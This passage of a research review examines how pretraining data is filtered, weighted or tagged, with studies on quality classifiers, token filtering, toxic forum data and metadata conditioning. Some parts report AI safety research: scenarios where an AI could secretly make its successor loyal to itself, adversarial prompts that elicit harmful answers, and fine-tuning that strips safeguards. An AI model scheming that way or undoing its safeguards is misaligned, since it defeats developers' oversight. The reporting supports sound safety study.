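The GPT-3 filter is old, and the evidence about newer classifiers is less direct. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested three of them on 100,000 documents from FineWeb. A language model rewrote each document in the style of a Wikipedia article and was instructed to preserve the information. All three classifiers scored the rewrites higher on average than the originals.

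| Classifier | Original | Wikipedia style |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC, trained on Mixtral's ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC, trained on Nemotron's ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 |

Depending on the classifier, about 5 to 7 per cent of the rewritten documents passed the usual cut-off of 3, although the originals had scored 2 or less. Rewriting a false claim in the style of an encyclopedia does not make it true, so a score that rises with the style cannot be a pure measure of reliability. The researchers acknowledge that the rewriting model may have introduced or removed some errors, but that is unlikely to explain why scores rose on average in all 26 subject areas they examined.

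Part of the problem is the language model whose ratings the classifiers learn from. Three people rated each of 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Classifiers also differ in which websites they rate highly. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers rated highly in one crawl. Only 368 of the 1,000 domains that contributed most to each selection were the same. Even Wikipedia scored low in *It's All Training* (2026), where 100 English Wikipedia documents averaged 1.64 on FineWeb-Edu's measure of educational value, well below the cut-off of 3. A set of machine-written training texts averaged 2.23.

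News does even worse under a DCLM-style filter. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples. It gave many well-written texts, especially ones resembling news articles, a 0 per cent chance of being high quality. The paper suggests that the classifier may have learned to reject anything not written as questions and answers. The Gazette's accurate report on the town budget might therefore pass the GPT-3 filter, which gives professional news high scores, but fail the DCLM one.

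Gururangan and colleagues compared scores with the factuality of the publisher, but none of these newer tests does. Their comparison could easily be repeated with FineWeb-Edu, because the classifier is public and a list of rated outlets already exists. It might well show a weak link between score and reliability, since a page that explains photosynthesis to schoolchildren is probably more accurate than the average web page. But the effect of rewriting suggests that much of the score would still depend on style.

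### Adding accuracy to the criteria

Some filters do assess accuracy, including JoyAI-LLM Flash's and one built by Godey and colleagues, who had Llama 3.1 label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality using six criteria. The first was factual reliability and the use of credible sources, and the others were clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. They then trained a small classifier to predict the label.

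Combining the criteria loses most of the information about accuracy. A false article that is clear, detailed and grammatical scores well on most of the criteria, while an accurate note in broken English scores badly, and the final label does not show why. The classifier also reads only the first 512 tokens of each document, so false claims after that point don't affect the label. A developer who wanted to use accuracy as a trust score would have to rate it separately and test the ratings against checked facts.

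### Which scores carry information about conduct

A few of these scores are related to how people behave, mostly by accident. The GPT-3 filter's penalty for "I" and "you" would remove some quarrels, but it would also remove friendly advice, because people use the same pronouns for both. The DCLM classifier was trained on answers written to help somebody, so it may give higher scores to polite and patient writing. But Wettig and colleagues found that the classifier kept far more comment sections than FineWeb-Edu did. If the machine-written answers among its examples flatter the user, it could also learn to score flattery highly, though none of these studies tested for that.

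WebOrganizer's format labels could be more useful, because a developer could use the comment-section label to find pages where strangers argue, whatever the website's reputation. But each page gets only one format, so the developer would first have to separate the comments from the article on a page like the Gazette's.

Among DataMan's criteria, "sensitivity" comes closest to measuring conduct. A text gets a high rating if it handles sensitive topics appropriately and contains little inappropriate content. When Peng and colleagues tested their instructions, they used crude social media posts and thoughtless jokes as examples of low sensitivity. The criterion covers some abuse, but a sales page that flatters and deceives its readers in polite language could still get a 5.

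Selecting text by this criterion did not make models less able. Peng and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on 30 billion tokens chosen for high sensitivity, averaged 48.3 per cent on ten standard tests, compared with 44.9 for a model trained on randomly chosen text. A model trained on text chosen for "accuracy" averaged 47.7. The researchers did not measure whether selecting for sensitivity made the model less abusive or more honest.

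A newer classifier called propella-1 rates safety and integrity separately from educational value. In *It's All Training*, Wikipedia text scored high on both, despite its modest FineWeb-Edu score. Separate ratings would let a developer keep a rough but decent forum and remove a well-written page of abuse, which is impossible with a single quality score. Developers who mainly want to remove abuse can also use classifiers trained to detect harmful content.

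## Removing or down-weighting low-scored text

The same document scores can produce very different training sets, depending on how a developer uses them. The developer can delete every document that scores below a cut-off, keep low-scored text but give it less influence in training, or remove single passages and keep the rest of the page.

### Four methods on one small corpus

This invented corpus has four documents and 10,000 tokens. The last column counts the tokens in insults, flattery or pressure to buy.

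| Document | Trust score | Tokens | Bad conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gazette's budget report, with comments | 0.9 | 2,800 | 300 |
| Thread on a gardening forum | 0.6 | 2,200 | 0 |
| Polite essay crediting the pyramids to visitors from space | 0.2 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Sales page for a fake cure | 0.1 | 2,000 | 300 |

A *hard threshold* keeps a document d only if its score s(d) reaches a cut-off τ:

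keep d if s(d) ≥ τ.

With τ at 0.5, the developer keeps the Gazette page and the forum thread, 5,000 tokens in total. A small error in a score near the cut-off can determine whether a document is kept. If a rater had given the forum 0.49, the developer would have removed the whole thread.

*Proportional sampling* picks documents at random, with a higher probability for higher scores:

p(d) = s(d) / Σ s(d′),

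where the sum covers all the documents. The four scores add up to 1.8, so each pick has a probability of 0.50 of being the Gazette page, 0.33 the forum, 0.11 the essay and 0.06 the sales page. To fill 10,000 tokens, the developer would use the Gazette page 1.9 times on average and the sales page 0.2 times.

*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes down-weighting text repeatedly. A model compares documents in pairs, the developer multiplies each document's probability by the share of comparisons it wins, and a new model trained on the reweighted data repeats the process. Young argues that this treats text with both good and bad uses, such as some chemistry, more gently than a threshold would, because borderline documents become rarer without disappearing. The paper reports no experiments.

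*Loss weighting* leaves the corpus alone and changes how much the model learns from each document. Training minimises

L = Σ w(d) · ℓ(d) / Σ w(d) · n(d),

where ℓ(d) is the model's total prediction error on a document, n(d) is its number of tokens and w(d) is its weight. If the weight equals the trust score, the Gazette page counts as 0.9 × 2,800 = 2,520 tokens and the sales page as 0.1 × 2,000 = 200. The resulting shares are the same as the average shares under proportional sampling. However, loss weighting uses every document exactly once and spends as much computing power on the sales page as on any other text of that length. Sampling saves that effort but repeats the trusted documents.

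Giving a document a weight of zero stops the model from learning to produce it. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) made the filtered comparison model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* this way, by setting the loss to zero on every document that a safety classifier rated 3 or higher on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). These documents contained 5.5 per cent of the tokens. The rest of the training sequence was the same as the unfiltered model's.

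*Token filtering* applies the same idea to single tokens:

L = Σ m(t) · ℓ(t) / Σ m(t),

where m(t) is 0 for an unwanted token and 1 for any other. A perfect classifier for bad conduct would drop 600 tokens of the small corpus and keep 9,400. A domain's trust score cannot select these tokens, because it is the same for the whole page.

The table shows how much of the training text comes from each document under each method, and how much of it is bad conduct.

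| Method | Gazette page | Forum | Essay | Sales page | Bad conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 28% | 22% | 30% | 20% | 6.0% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 6.0% |
| Sampling or loss weighting | 54% | 28% | 13% | 4% | 6.5% |
| Perfect token filter for conduct | 27% | 23% | 32% | 18% | 0% |

The trust-score methods remove most or all of the text about pyramids and fake cures, but they don't reduce the share of bad conduct, because half of it comes from the Gazette's commenters. The token filter removes the bad conduct but leaves the false claims. In a corpus with more sales pages and fewer abusive commenters, trust scores would reduce both false claims and bad conduct.

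### Removing words instead of pages

Rathi and Radford (2026) compared token filtering with document filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and tried to stop them from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

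They filtered tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads a medical word when it predicts the words that follow, but does not learn to produce it. Removal also replaces the word with a placeholder, which hides it completely but leaves gaps in the sentences the model learns from.

The researchers filtered out between 3 and 50 per cent of all training tokens for models with 521 million parameters. When token filtering and document filtering reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about a thirtieth after document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from two medical exams,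 with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

In this case, the models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, despite the worry that a model may need to know a subject to refuse questions about it.

These results concern knowledge, and it isn't clear that they would carry over to behaviour. An insult is often a few words long, so a token filter could remove it from a comment and keep the argument around it. Deceit is harder to isolate, because a sales page may mislead readers by what it leaves out, without any single token being deceptive.

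### Quality, toxicity and source in base models

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues published the first large public comparison of filters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying a quality filter and a toxicity filter separately. The quality filter rated documents by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The toxicity filter used Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums to detect profanity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. The researchers then gave the models prompts that tend to draw out offensive text and measured how often the continuations were toxic.

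The strictest version of the toxicity filter kept 61 per cent of the C4 dataset. Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output, but they were also the worst at recognising toxic language after further training for that task. Under the strictest filter, question-answering scores fell by an average of 2.7 per cent, although some of that loss may be due to having less text.

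The quality filter had the opposite effects. Its mildest version kept 91 per cent of the text and raised question-answering scores by an average of 2.5 per cent, but quality filtering made the models' output more toxic. Part of the reason is probably that toxic documents in these datasets had higher average quality scores than the others. Books, for instance, are well edited but contain more profanity and sexual content than the other collections. There must be another cause too, because removing the documents with the highest quality scores also made the output more toxic.

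Longpre and colleagues also removed whole collections, one at a time, from the Pile, a dataset with 22 sources. This is closer to filtering by publisher. The table shows some of the results, with toxic output averaged over three tests and compared with that of a model trained on the full dataset.

| Collection removed | Share of the data | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% |
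| OpenWeb, a set of web pages | 6.9% | −5.2% |
| Academic papers | 12.9% | −1.2% |
| Social media and conversations | 1.2% | +0.4% |
| Legal texts | 9.0% | +0.8% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% |

Leaving out Wikipedia, which would get a high trust score, made the models' output more toxic, as a supporter of trust scoring would predict. But removing social media, where one might expect most of the insults, made almost no difference, perhaps because the collection is so small. Removing books helped more than removing any other collection in the table, but the evidence for this is weak. About two thirds of the improvement comes from one test, on which the score fell from 4.6 to 4.0, with a margin of error of 0.7 or 0.8 on each figure.

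The researchers measured toxic output only in base models, so the results do not show whether the differences would survive the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant.

### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to suppress

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The forum's share ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in five-point steps, so the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance. Because the toxic text came from one website, the version trained without it shows the effect of a source filter that removes the whole forum.

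The team then tried four ways of making the models less toxic. They told the model in the prompt to be respectful, post-trained it on example answers, post-trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and steered its activations, as in the persona-vector study. The table compares the clean model with the one whose training data was 10 per cent 4chan. The scores are from Perspective API and range from 0 to 100, where lower means less toxic. Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP) are sets of test prompts.

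| Treatment | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | RTP: clean | RTP: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

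The model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the one trained without it before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. A developer who tested only the base models would have concluded that the forum was harmful, removed it, and ended up with a more toxic assistant.

The advantage of the model trained on 4chan depends on the treatment, and was only about two points with example answers. The steering results are partly misleading, because steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering raised the prediction error to 3.23 in the 4chan model, compared with 2.88 in the clean one. A fairer comparison would use models with similar error. At medium strength, the 4chan model had an error of 2.85 and a toxicity score of 14.3 on Real Toxicity Prompts, about the same as the clean model's 13.3 under strong steering. On Toxigen it still had a large advantage,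 scoring 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8.

The clearest result came after preference training, when the 4chan model was less than half as toxic as the clean model on Real Toxicity Prompts. The two models had nearly the same prediction error (2.73 and 2.71).

Li and colleagues explain this by how a network represents concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. The paper measures the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as

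E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j,

where v(i) is the concept's direction, with a length of 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and a value of 1 that it lies on the same line as one of them. If a model has seen little toxic text, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with directions for harmless things, and pushing against toxicity will damage those too.

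In a tiny network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, adding more examples of a rare group of patterns reduced that group's overlap. In the Olmo models, simple classifiers applied to the activations detected toxic text about one percentage point better when 4chan made up 25 per cent of the training data. That difference is statistically clear but small, so other causes may contribute to the large effect of preference training.

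The team also attacked the models with prompts optimised to get harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 per cent of requests to the clean model and 82 per cent to the 4chan model. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46 and 38.5 per cent. The test used only 200 requests, so the difference between the two steered models could be due to chance.

Toxic text may do more harm when it is added late in training. That could explain why this result differs from the "brain rot" experiment, in which junk posts made assistants more willing to help with harmful requests. Xing and colleagues gave the junk to finished assistants, whereas Li and colleagues mixed the abuse into pretraining, when the model was still forming its concepts. The Olmo models were also small and were trained on little text by current standards, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right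 share of toxic text by experiment.

### Why removal works better for knowledge

Removing text has worked best for keeping out technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They filtered documents by content, using a list of keywords to pick out suspicious ones and then a classifier to judge which of these to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, about 8.4 per cent of the main pretraining set.

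The filtered models had little of the unwanted knowledge. They scored at about chance on a version of the test that did not show the possible answers together. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

More importantly, the effect lasted. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the missing biology, and the models still resisted this training better than models with post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it but had no effect on the filtered models.

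Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user put in the prompt, but circuit breaking did, so the two methods complement each other. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text.

Filters for toxic text have not given this kind of lasting protection. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, a 2025 project that filtered its data for harmful content in general, and found that these were not consistently harder to corrupt by further training than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works better for precise knowledge, such as a laboratory procedure, because it appears in only a small part of the training data and a model cannot easily work it out from other text. Toxicity and a willingness to help with harmful requests are propensities, which don't need precise knowledge. A model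 that knows the language well and has read about angry people can write an insult even if the developer removed every abusive forum.

This hypothesis fits the results so far, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of filter in the same set of models. The persona-vector study supports it indirectly, because the unpleasant traits formed so early in pretraining.

If the hypothesis is right, trust scores should reduce false claims more than bad conduct, and should work better for some false claims than for others. A made-up dosage for a fake cure is as precise as a laboratory procedure. If it appears only on a few dozen sales sites, removing those sites would keep the model from learning it. A popular myth, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, also appears in novels, comment sections and articles that correct it, so the model would still learn it even if the developer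 removed every unreliable site.

### Adding good examples

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared removing examples of bad conduct with adding examples of good conduct. Much writing about AI describes machines that deceive or rebel, and a model may learn from it how an AI is supposed to act. The team trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of selected text.

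The first model was trained on unfiltered data. For the second, the team removed most text about AI and all the text it could find about hostile intelligent machines. It replaced this text, 9.3 per cent of the documents in the main training stage, with other web text. The last two models were trained on unfiltered data plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the tokens. The documents for one model described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and those for the other described AI systems behaving well.

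The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action. The added documents dealt with situations like those in the first set of scenarios but not the second, so the second set is a better test of whether the documents affect behaviour in situations they don't cover.

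| Training data | Scenarios covered by added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. A model trained with both did about as well as the one with good examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it. The model with filtering alone was trained on hardly any text about such situations.

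The team then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good examples. The filtered model also remained clearly worse than the one trained on good examples. The model with added bad examples had been the worst of the four on the first set of scenarios before post-training, but afterwards it was better than the unfiltered one. Li and colleagues found the same reversal with 4chan.

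Good examples also worked when the team added them late. With 500 million tokens of them in a short final stage of pretraining, the finished assistant chose the bad action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when the examples appeared throughout pretraining. Adding good examples slightly reduced ability. Averaged over seven tests, the assistants trained on them scored between 45 and 47 per cent, compared with 48 for the filtered assistant and 49 for the unfiltered one.

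These figures measure which of two written options a model prefers, and that may differ from what it would do if it could act. The team trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the drop from 45 to 9 per cent is probably too large to be.

Trust scores would not have produced the filtered dataset, because text about misbehaving AI includes well-known novels and careful research papers, whose publishers would mostly score well. The filter improved the model's behaviour because it selected text by subject matter.

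### The cost of wrong labels

All these methods rely on labels, and at this scale even a small error rate affects a lot of text. In the dataset that Minder and colleagues used, documents rated 3 or higher for harm contained 27.6 billion tokens. If a tenth of that text were harmless, the filter would discard nearly 2.8 billion tokens unnecessarily.

The two-step filter in *Deep Ignorance* suggests how often a crude keyword list flags harmless text. In the last stage of pretraining, the list flagged 9.36 per cent of the documents, but the classifier that reviewed them removed only 4.96 per cent of the total. Almost half of the flagged documents were therefore harmless according to the classifier, presumably because many ordinary biology texts use words such as "pathogen". The classifier makes mistakes too, so the true share could be higher or lower.

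The cut-off also matters. Perspective API scores text by how likely it is to be toxic, and the strictest filter in *A Pretrainer's Guide* removed everything above 0.3. Many of the removed documents must therefore have been ones the classifier rated as more likely to be harmless than toxic, which would help explain why the filter removed 39 per cent of the dataset.

Missed documents may matter more if the aim is to remove knowledge, since a model might learn a dangerous procedure from a few of them. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still be highly effective if they lowered its cut-off, so that it caught more of the unwanted text, and trained the model with enough computing power. Lowering the cut-off also removes more good text. Young suggests filtering more than once. If the first round removes 80 per cent of the harmful text and the second removes half of the rest, 10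 per cent remains. But a filter that wrongly removes 5 per cent of the good text each time would remove almost 10 per cent of it in two rounds.

Trust scores apply to whole websites, so one mistaken rating can remove a newspaper's entire archive, whereas a classifier that misjudges a page removes only that page. However, a newspaper can look up its rating and dispute it, which is hardly possible for the writer of one misjudged page among billions.

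### When to remove text and when to keep it

The case for removing text is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights and wants to keep specific knowledge out of the model. Anyone with the weights can undo post-training, but cannot easily add the missing knowledge. Removal also makes sense for a model that will be used without post-training, because base models trained on less toxic text generally produced less toxic output.

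The case for keeping bad text is strongest for an assistant that the developer post-trains and runs on their own computers. Such a model can learn from abuse what to avoid, and post-training can then suppress abusive output more effectively. A model that moderates comments also needs to recognise insults. In *A Pretrainer's Guide*, the models best at this were trained on data with the *least* toxic documents removed.

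These results suggest treating false claims and bad conduct differently in trust scoring. A developer could remove sites that specialise in distinctive false claims, such as those selling fake cures, and deal with abuse and deceit by adding good examples and improving post-training. This is an inference from filters on toxicity, topic and type of source, because none of the experiments selected text by a score for factual reliability.

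The experiments with 4chan come closest to testing down-weighting, because they varied how much of the training data came from one source. After preference training, toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts was 29.7 with no 4chan text, 19.9 when it made up 5 per cent of the data, 13.0 at 10 per cent, 13.2 at 15 per cent and 16.0 at 20 per cent. Cutting the forum's share from 20 to 10 per cent therefore lowered toxicity, but cutting it from 10 per cent to nothing more than doubled it. A developer who down-weights a source needs to know how much of that kind of text the crawl already contains, since the same cut could make the finished assistant better or worse.

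## Labelling text by source instead of removing it

A developer can tag abusive or misleading text by source instead of removing it, so that the model can still learn from it. The model learns what text with each tag is like, and the developer can then ask it for only one kind.

### Predicting a document from its tag

In conditional training, the model reads a tag c before each document x, and training pushes up

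log P(x | c) = log P(x₁ | c) + log P(x₂ | c, x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The sum usually leaves out the tokens of the tag itself, so the model learns to use the tag but not to write it.

Suppose that an insult follows the mayor's name 30 per cent of the time in comment threads and 1 per cent of the time in news reports, and that half of the mentions come from each. A model trained without tags, given only the name, should put the probability of an insult at 15.5 per cent. A model trained with tags can put it at 30 per cent after the tag for comments and 1 per cent after the tag for news. If the prompt has no tag, the model has to infer the kind of text from the words:

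P(next word | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) · P(next word | prompt, c),

where the sum covers all the tags. A long and sober prompt makes news more likely, and insults less so.

This works only if the tag separates the two kinds of text. If gazette.example precedes both the reports and the comments, a developer who asks the model for text from the Gazette could get either.

The table shows how an invented sales page at cures.example would appear under each of the main schemes. Words in brackets stand for special tokens. The last three rows assume that the developer flagged the page as harmful.

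| Scheme | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Removal | Nothing |
| No label | Doctors are hiding this herb. It cures cancer in a week. Order today. |
| Preference score | (low score) Doctors are hiding this herb. It cures cancer in a week. Order today. |
| Address in front | URL: cures.example. Doctors are hiding this herb. It cures cancer in a week. Order today. |
| Address at the end | Doctors are hiding this herb. It cures cancer in a week. Order today. cures.example |
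| Warnings inside the text | Doctors are hiding (warning) this herb. It cures cancer in a week. (warning) Order today. |
| Verdict after each passage | Doctors are hiding this herb. It cures cancer in a week. Order today. (unsafe, and the type of harm) (end of text) |
| First-person comment | Doctors are hiding this herb. It cures cancer in a week. (assistant) I would not repeat this, because it could keep a patient from real treatment. Order today. |

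In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested preference scores from a reward model, a program that estimates how much people would like a text. According to Gao and colleagues, a user could then put a high score in the prompt to get text that people preferred. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did in models with around 100 million parameters. The scores rated the text itself, regardless of who published it.

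### Web addresses as tags

Gao and colleagues use web addresses as tags in a method called MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"). For the first 90 per cent of training, every document begins with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. For the last 10 per cent, they leave the addresses out so that the model also works without them.

The second stage was necessary. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3 per cent on ten standard tests when the prompts had no address, compared with 55.7 per cent for an ordinary model and 56.7 per cent for MeCo.

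These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same 56.7, so including the addresses cut the data needed by a third. MeCo also beat ordinary training at three other model sizes and on two other text collections, by between 0.2 and 1.1 points. The team trained each model only once. To estimate the effect of chance, they repeated the last tenth of the ordinary model's training on different data, and the average score varied by about 0.1 points. That probably understates the effect of chance, since all the versions shared the first nine tenths of training.

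Most of the ten tests measure knowledge and common sense. TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, comes closest to measuring factual reliability, and its results are much less consistent.

| Training text | Parameters | Ordinary model | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 1.6 billion | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| RefinedWeb | 1.6 billion | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| DCLM | 600 million | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| DCLM | 1.6 billion | 35.2 | 38.5 |
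| DCLM | 3 billion | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| DCLM | 8 billion | 35.2 | 35.0 |

Addresses raised the score on all three collections at 1.6 billion parameters, but lowered it at every other size. The test is so short that chance could explain most of these differences. The gain on C4 is less likely to be due to chance, though it comes from a single pair of models.

The gains in average score don't depend on what the addresses mean. When the team replaced each address with a random string, the average was still 56.7. With short topic labels written by another language model, it was 56.6. The gains seem to come from marking which documents belong together, since the model can learn on its own what each group is like. These results don't show that the model treats one group as more reliable than another.

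Small sites also contributed to the gain. When the team kept only the most common addresses and replaced the rest with "unknown", the average fell slightly.

### Asking for one kind of text

Readable addresses are useful for steering the model. On a test of common sense, MeCo scored 54.7 per cent with no address in the prompt, 53.6 with 4chan's address and 60.9 with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia website. Gao and colleagues also made up an address for each standard test, such as factquizmaster.com, and the average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2 per cent. The made-up addresses made almost no difference to the ordinary model.

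The team also ran one test of the models' behaviour. They sampled 4,096 short texts from each model, first with no address and then after en.wikipedia.org, and rated their toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier trained on nearly two million human-labelled comments. Adding the address made both models' texts less toxic. The reduction was larger for MeCo, where the paper calls it "several-fold".

The ordinary model may have improved because Wikipedia's address also appears in normal web text, usually near sober writing. Part of the reduction therefore comes from the prompt and would have happened without tags in training. The test was also easy, because a model given only Wikipedia's address will tend to write something like an encyclopedia article, which rarely contains insults. The team did not test an angry user message, which would push the model towards hostile writing.

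MeCo improves scores on standard tests without a web address in the prompt, but it reduces toxicity only when the prompt includes one. Gao and colleagues did not test whether either effect would survive post-training. Another drawback compared with removal is that anyone who controls the start of the prompt can ask for text like 4chan's as easily as text like Wikipedia's.

### Which labels help, and when

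*URLs Help, Topics Guide* compared several kinds of label on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Throughout training, the researchers mixed nine labelled documents with every unlabelled one. When the labels were full web addresses, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for topic and format gave no such benefit, nor did FineWeb-Edu's quality scores, rounded to 3, 4 or 5.

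Training with web addresses helped only when the prompt included five worked examples. After 100 billion tokens, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 per cent on such prompts, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary model. Without examples, the figures were 46.9 and 46.7. The researchers also tried MeCo's two-stage schedule but could not reproduce its advantage, possibly because they used different data and a different testing program.

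Quality scores did have some use as a request. Putting "Quality Score: 5" in the prompt raised the average of the model trained on those scores from 46.6 to 47.0 per cent. A developer can also exaggerate the effect of a label. The model predicts the next word once with the label and once without it, and the developer combines the two predictions:

new probability ∝ P(word | no label) · [P(word | label) / P(word | no label)]^γ.

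With γ = 1, the result is the ordinary labelled prediction. A higher γ pushes the model further in the label's direction. Suppose an insult has a probability of 15 per cent without a label and 3 per cent with the label of a polite source. Setting γ to 1.5, the value the researchers mostly used, lowers it to about 1.3 per cent. They applied the method to health and history prompts, not to insults.

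Some of the same researchers then found in *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) that quality scores had failed because they were too coarse. They multiplied the original scores by ten before dropping the decimals, which gave whole numbers from about 25 to 50. With these finer scores, the model again matched the 100-billion-token result after 60 billion tokens. Free-form topic labels also worked better than a fixed list of categories.

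| Label in front of the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, fine scale | 47.3 |
| Website name only | 47.2 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Five tokens with no meaning | 47.1 |

The last row is a reason for caution, because the average rose by 0.4 points even when Fan and colleagues put the same five new tokens in front of most of the training text, which gave the model no information about any document. They found that the model's attention to the tokens varied with the quality of the text that followed, as if it had learned part of the label from the text. All these gains are about one point or less, although the team averaged the results of the better methods over three training runs.

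Combining the address with the fine quality score sped up early training, but by the end the model did no better than an ordinary one. Putting labels at the end of a document, so that the model has to predict them after reading the text, gave smaller savings. The three-level score worked better than the fine one in that position, perhaps because predicting the exact number took effort away from other learning.

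Labels can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on an artificial language. Five choices between two sets of rules determined the grammar of each sentence, which made 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The tags revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. Half the training sentences had a tag. The models then completed new sentences without tags. The table gives the percentage of grammatical results for prompts of different lengths.

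| Choices revealed in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| 1 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

The failure on short prompts fits the second formula in this section. Without a tag, a model has to estimate P(c | prompt), the probability of each source given the words so far. Higuchi and colleagues examined the activations of the models trained with three or five choices revealed and found that these models could not identify the grammar from five tokens at all. The tags had apparently supplied this information during training. With longer prompts, these models matched the model trained without tags and in some cases did better.

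This may be why web addresses helped only on prompts with worked examples. It could matter for an assistant, because people often begin a conversation with a few words and no tag. But a web address helps predict the next word far less than a full description of the grammar does, and the grammar study involved no post-training, so the damage is probably milder in practice.

### Warnings for harmful text

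Labelling by web address cannot single out one abusive comment on a good website, so other researchers label the text itself, using a classifier for harm. Maini and colleagues did this in *Safety Pretraining*. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models from that project were no more resistant to further training than ordinary ones.

When the classifiers judged a passage unsafe, the team inserted a warning token at random points until warnings made up 5 per cent of the passage's length. Safe text never contained the token. The finished model can generate answers with a procedure called SafeBeam, which keeps several possible continuations at once. After each step, SafeBeam discards the half that are most likely to lead to a warning token next, then keeps the most probable of the others. The user never sees or writes the token, but the developer has to run SafeBeam.

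Maini and colleagues added their measures one at a time to models with 1.7 billion parameters. They post-trained each model to refuse harmful requests, then trained it further on harmless school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests.

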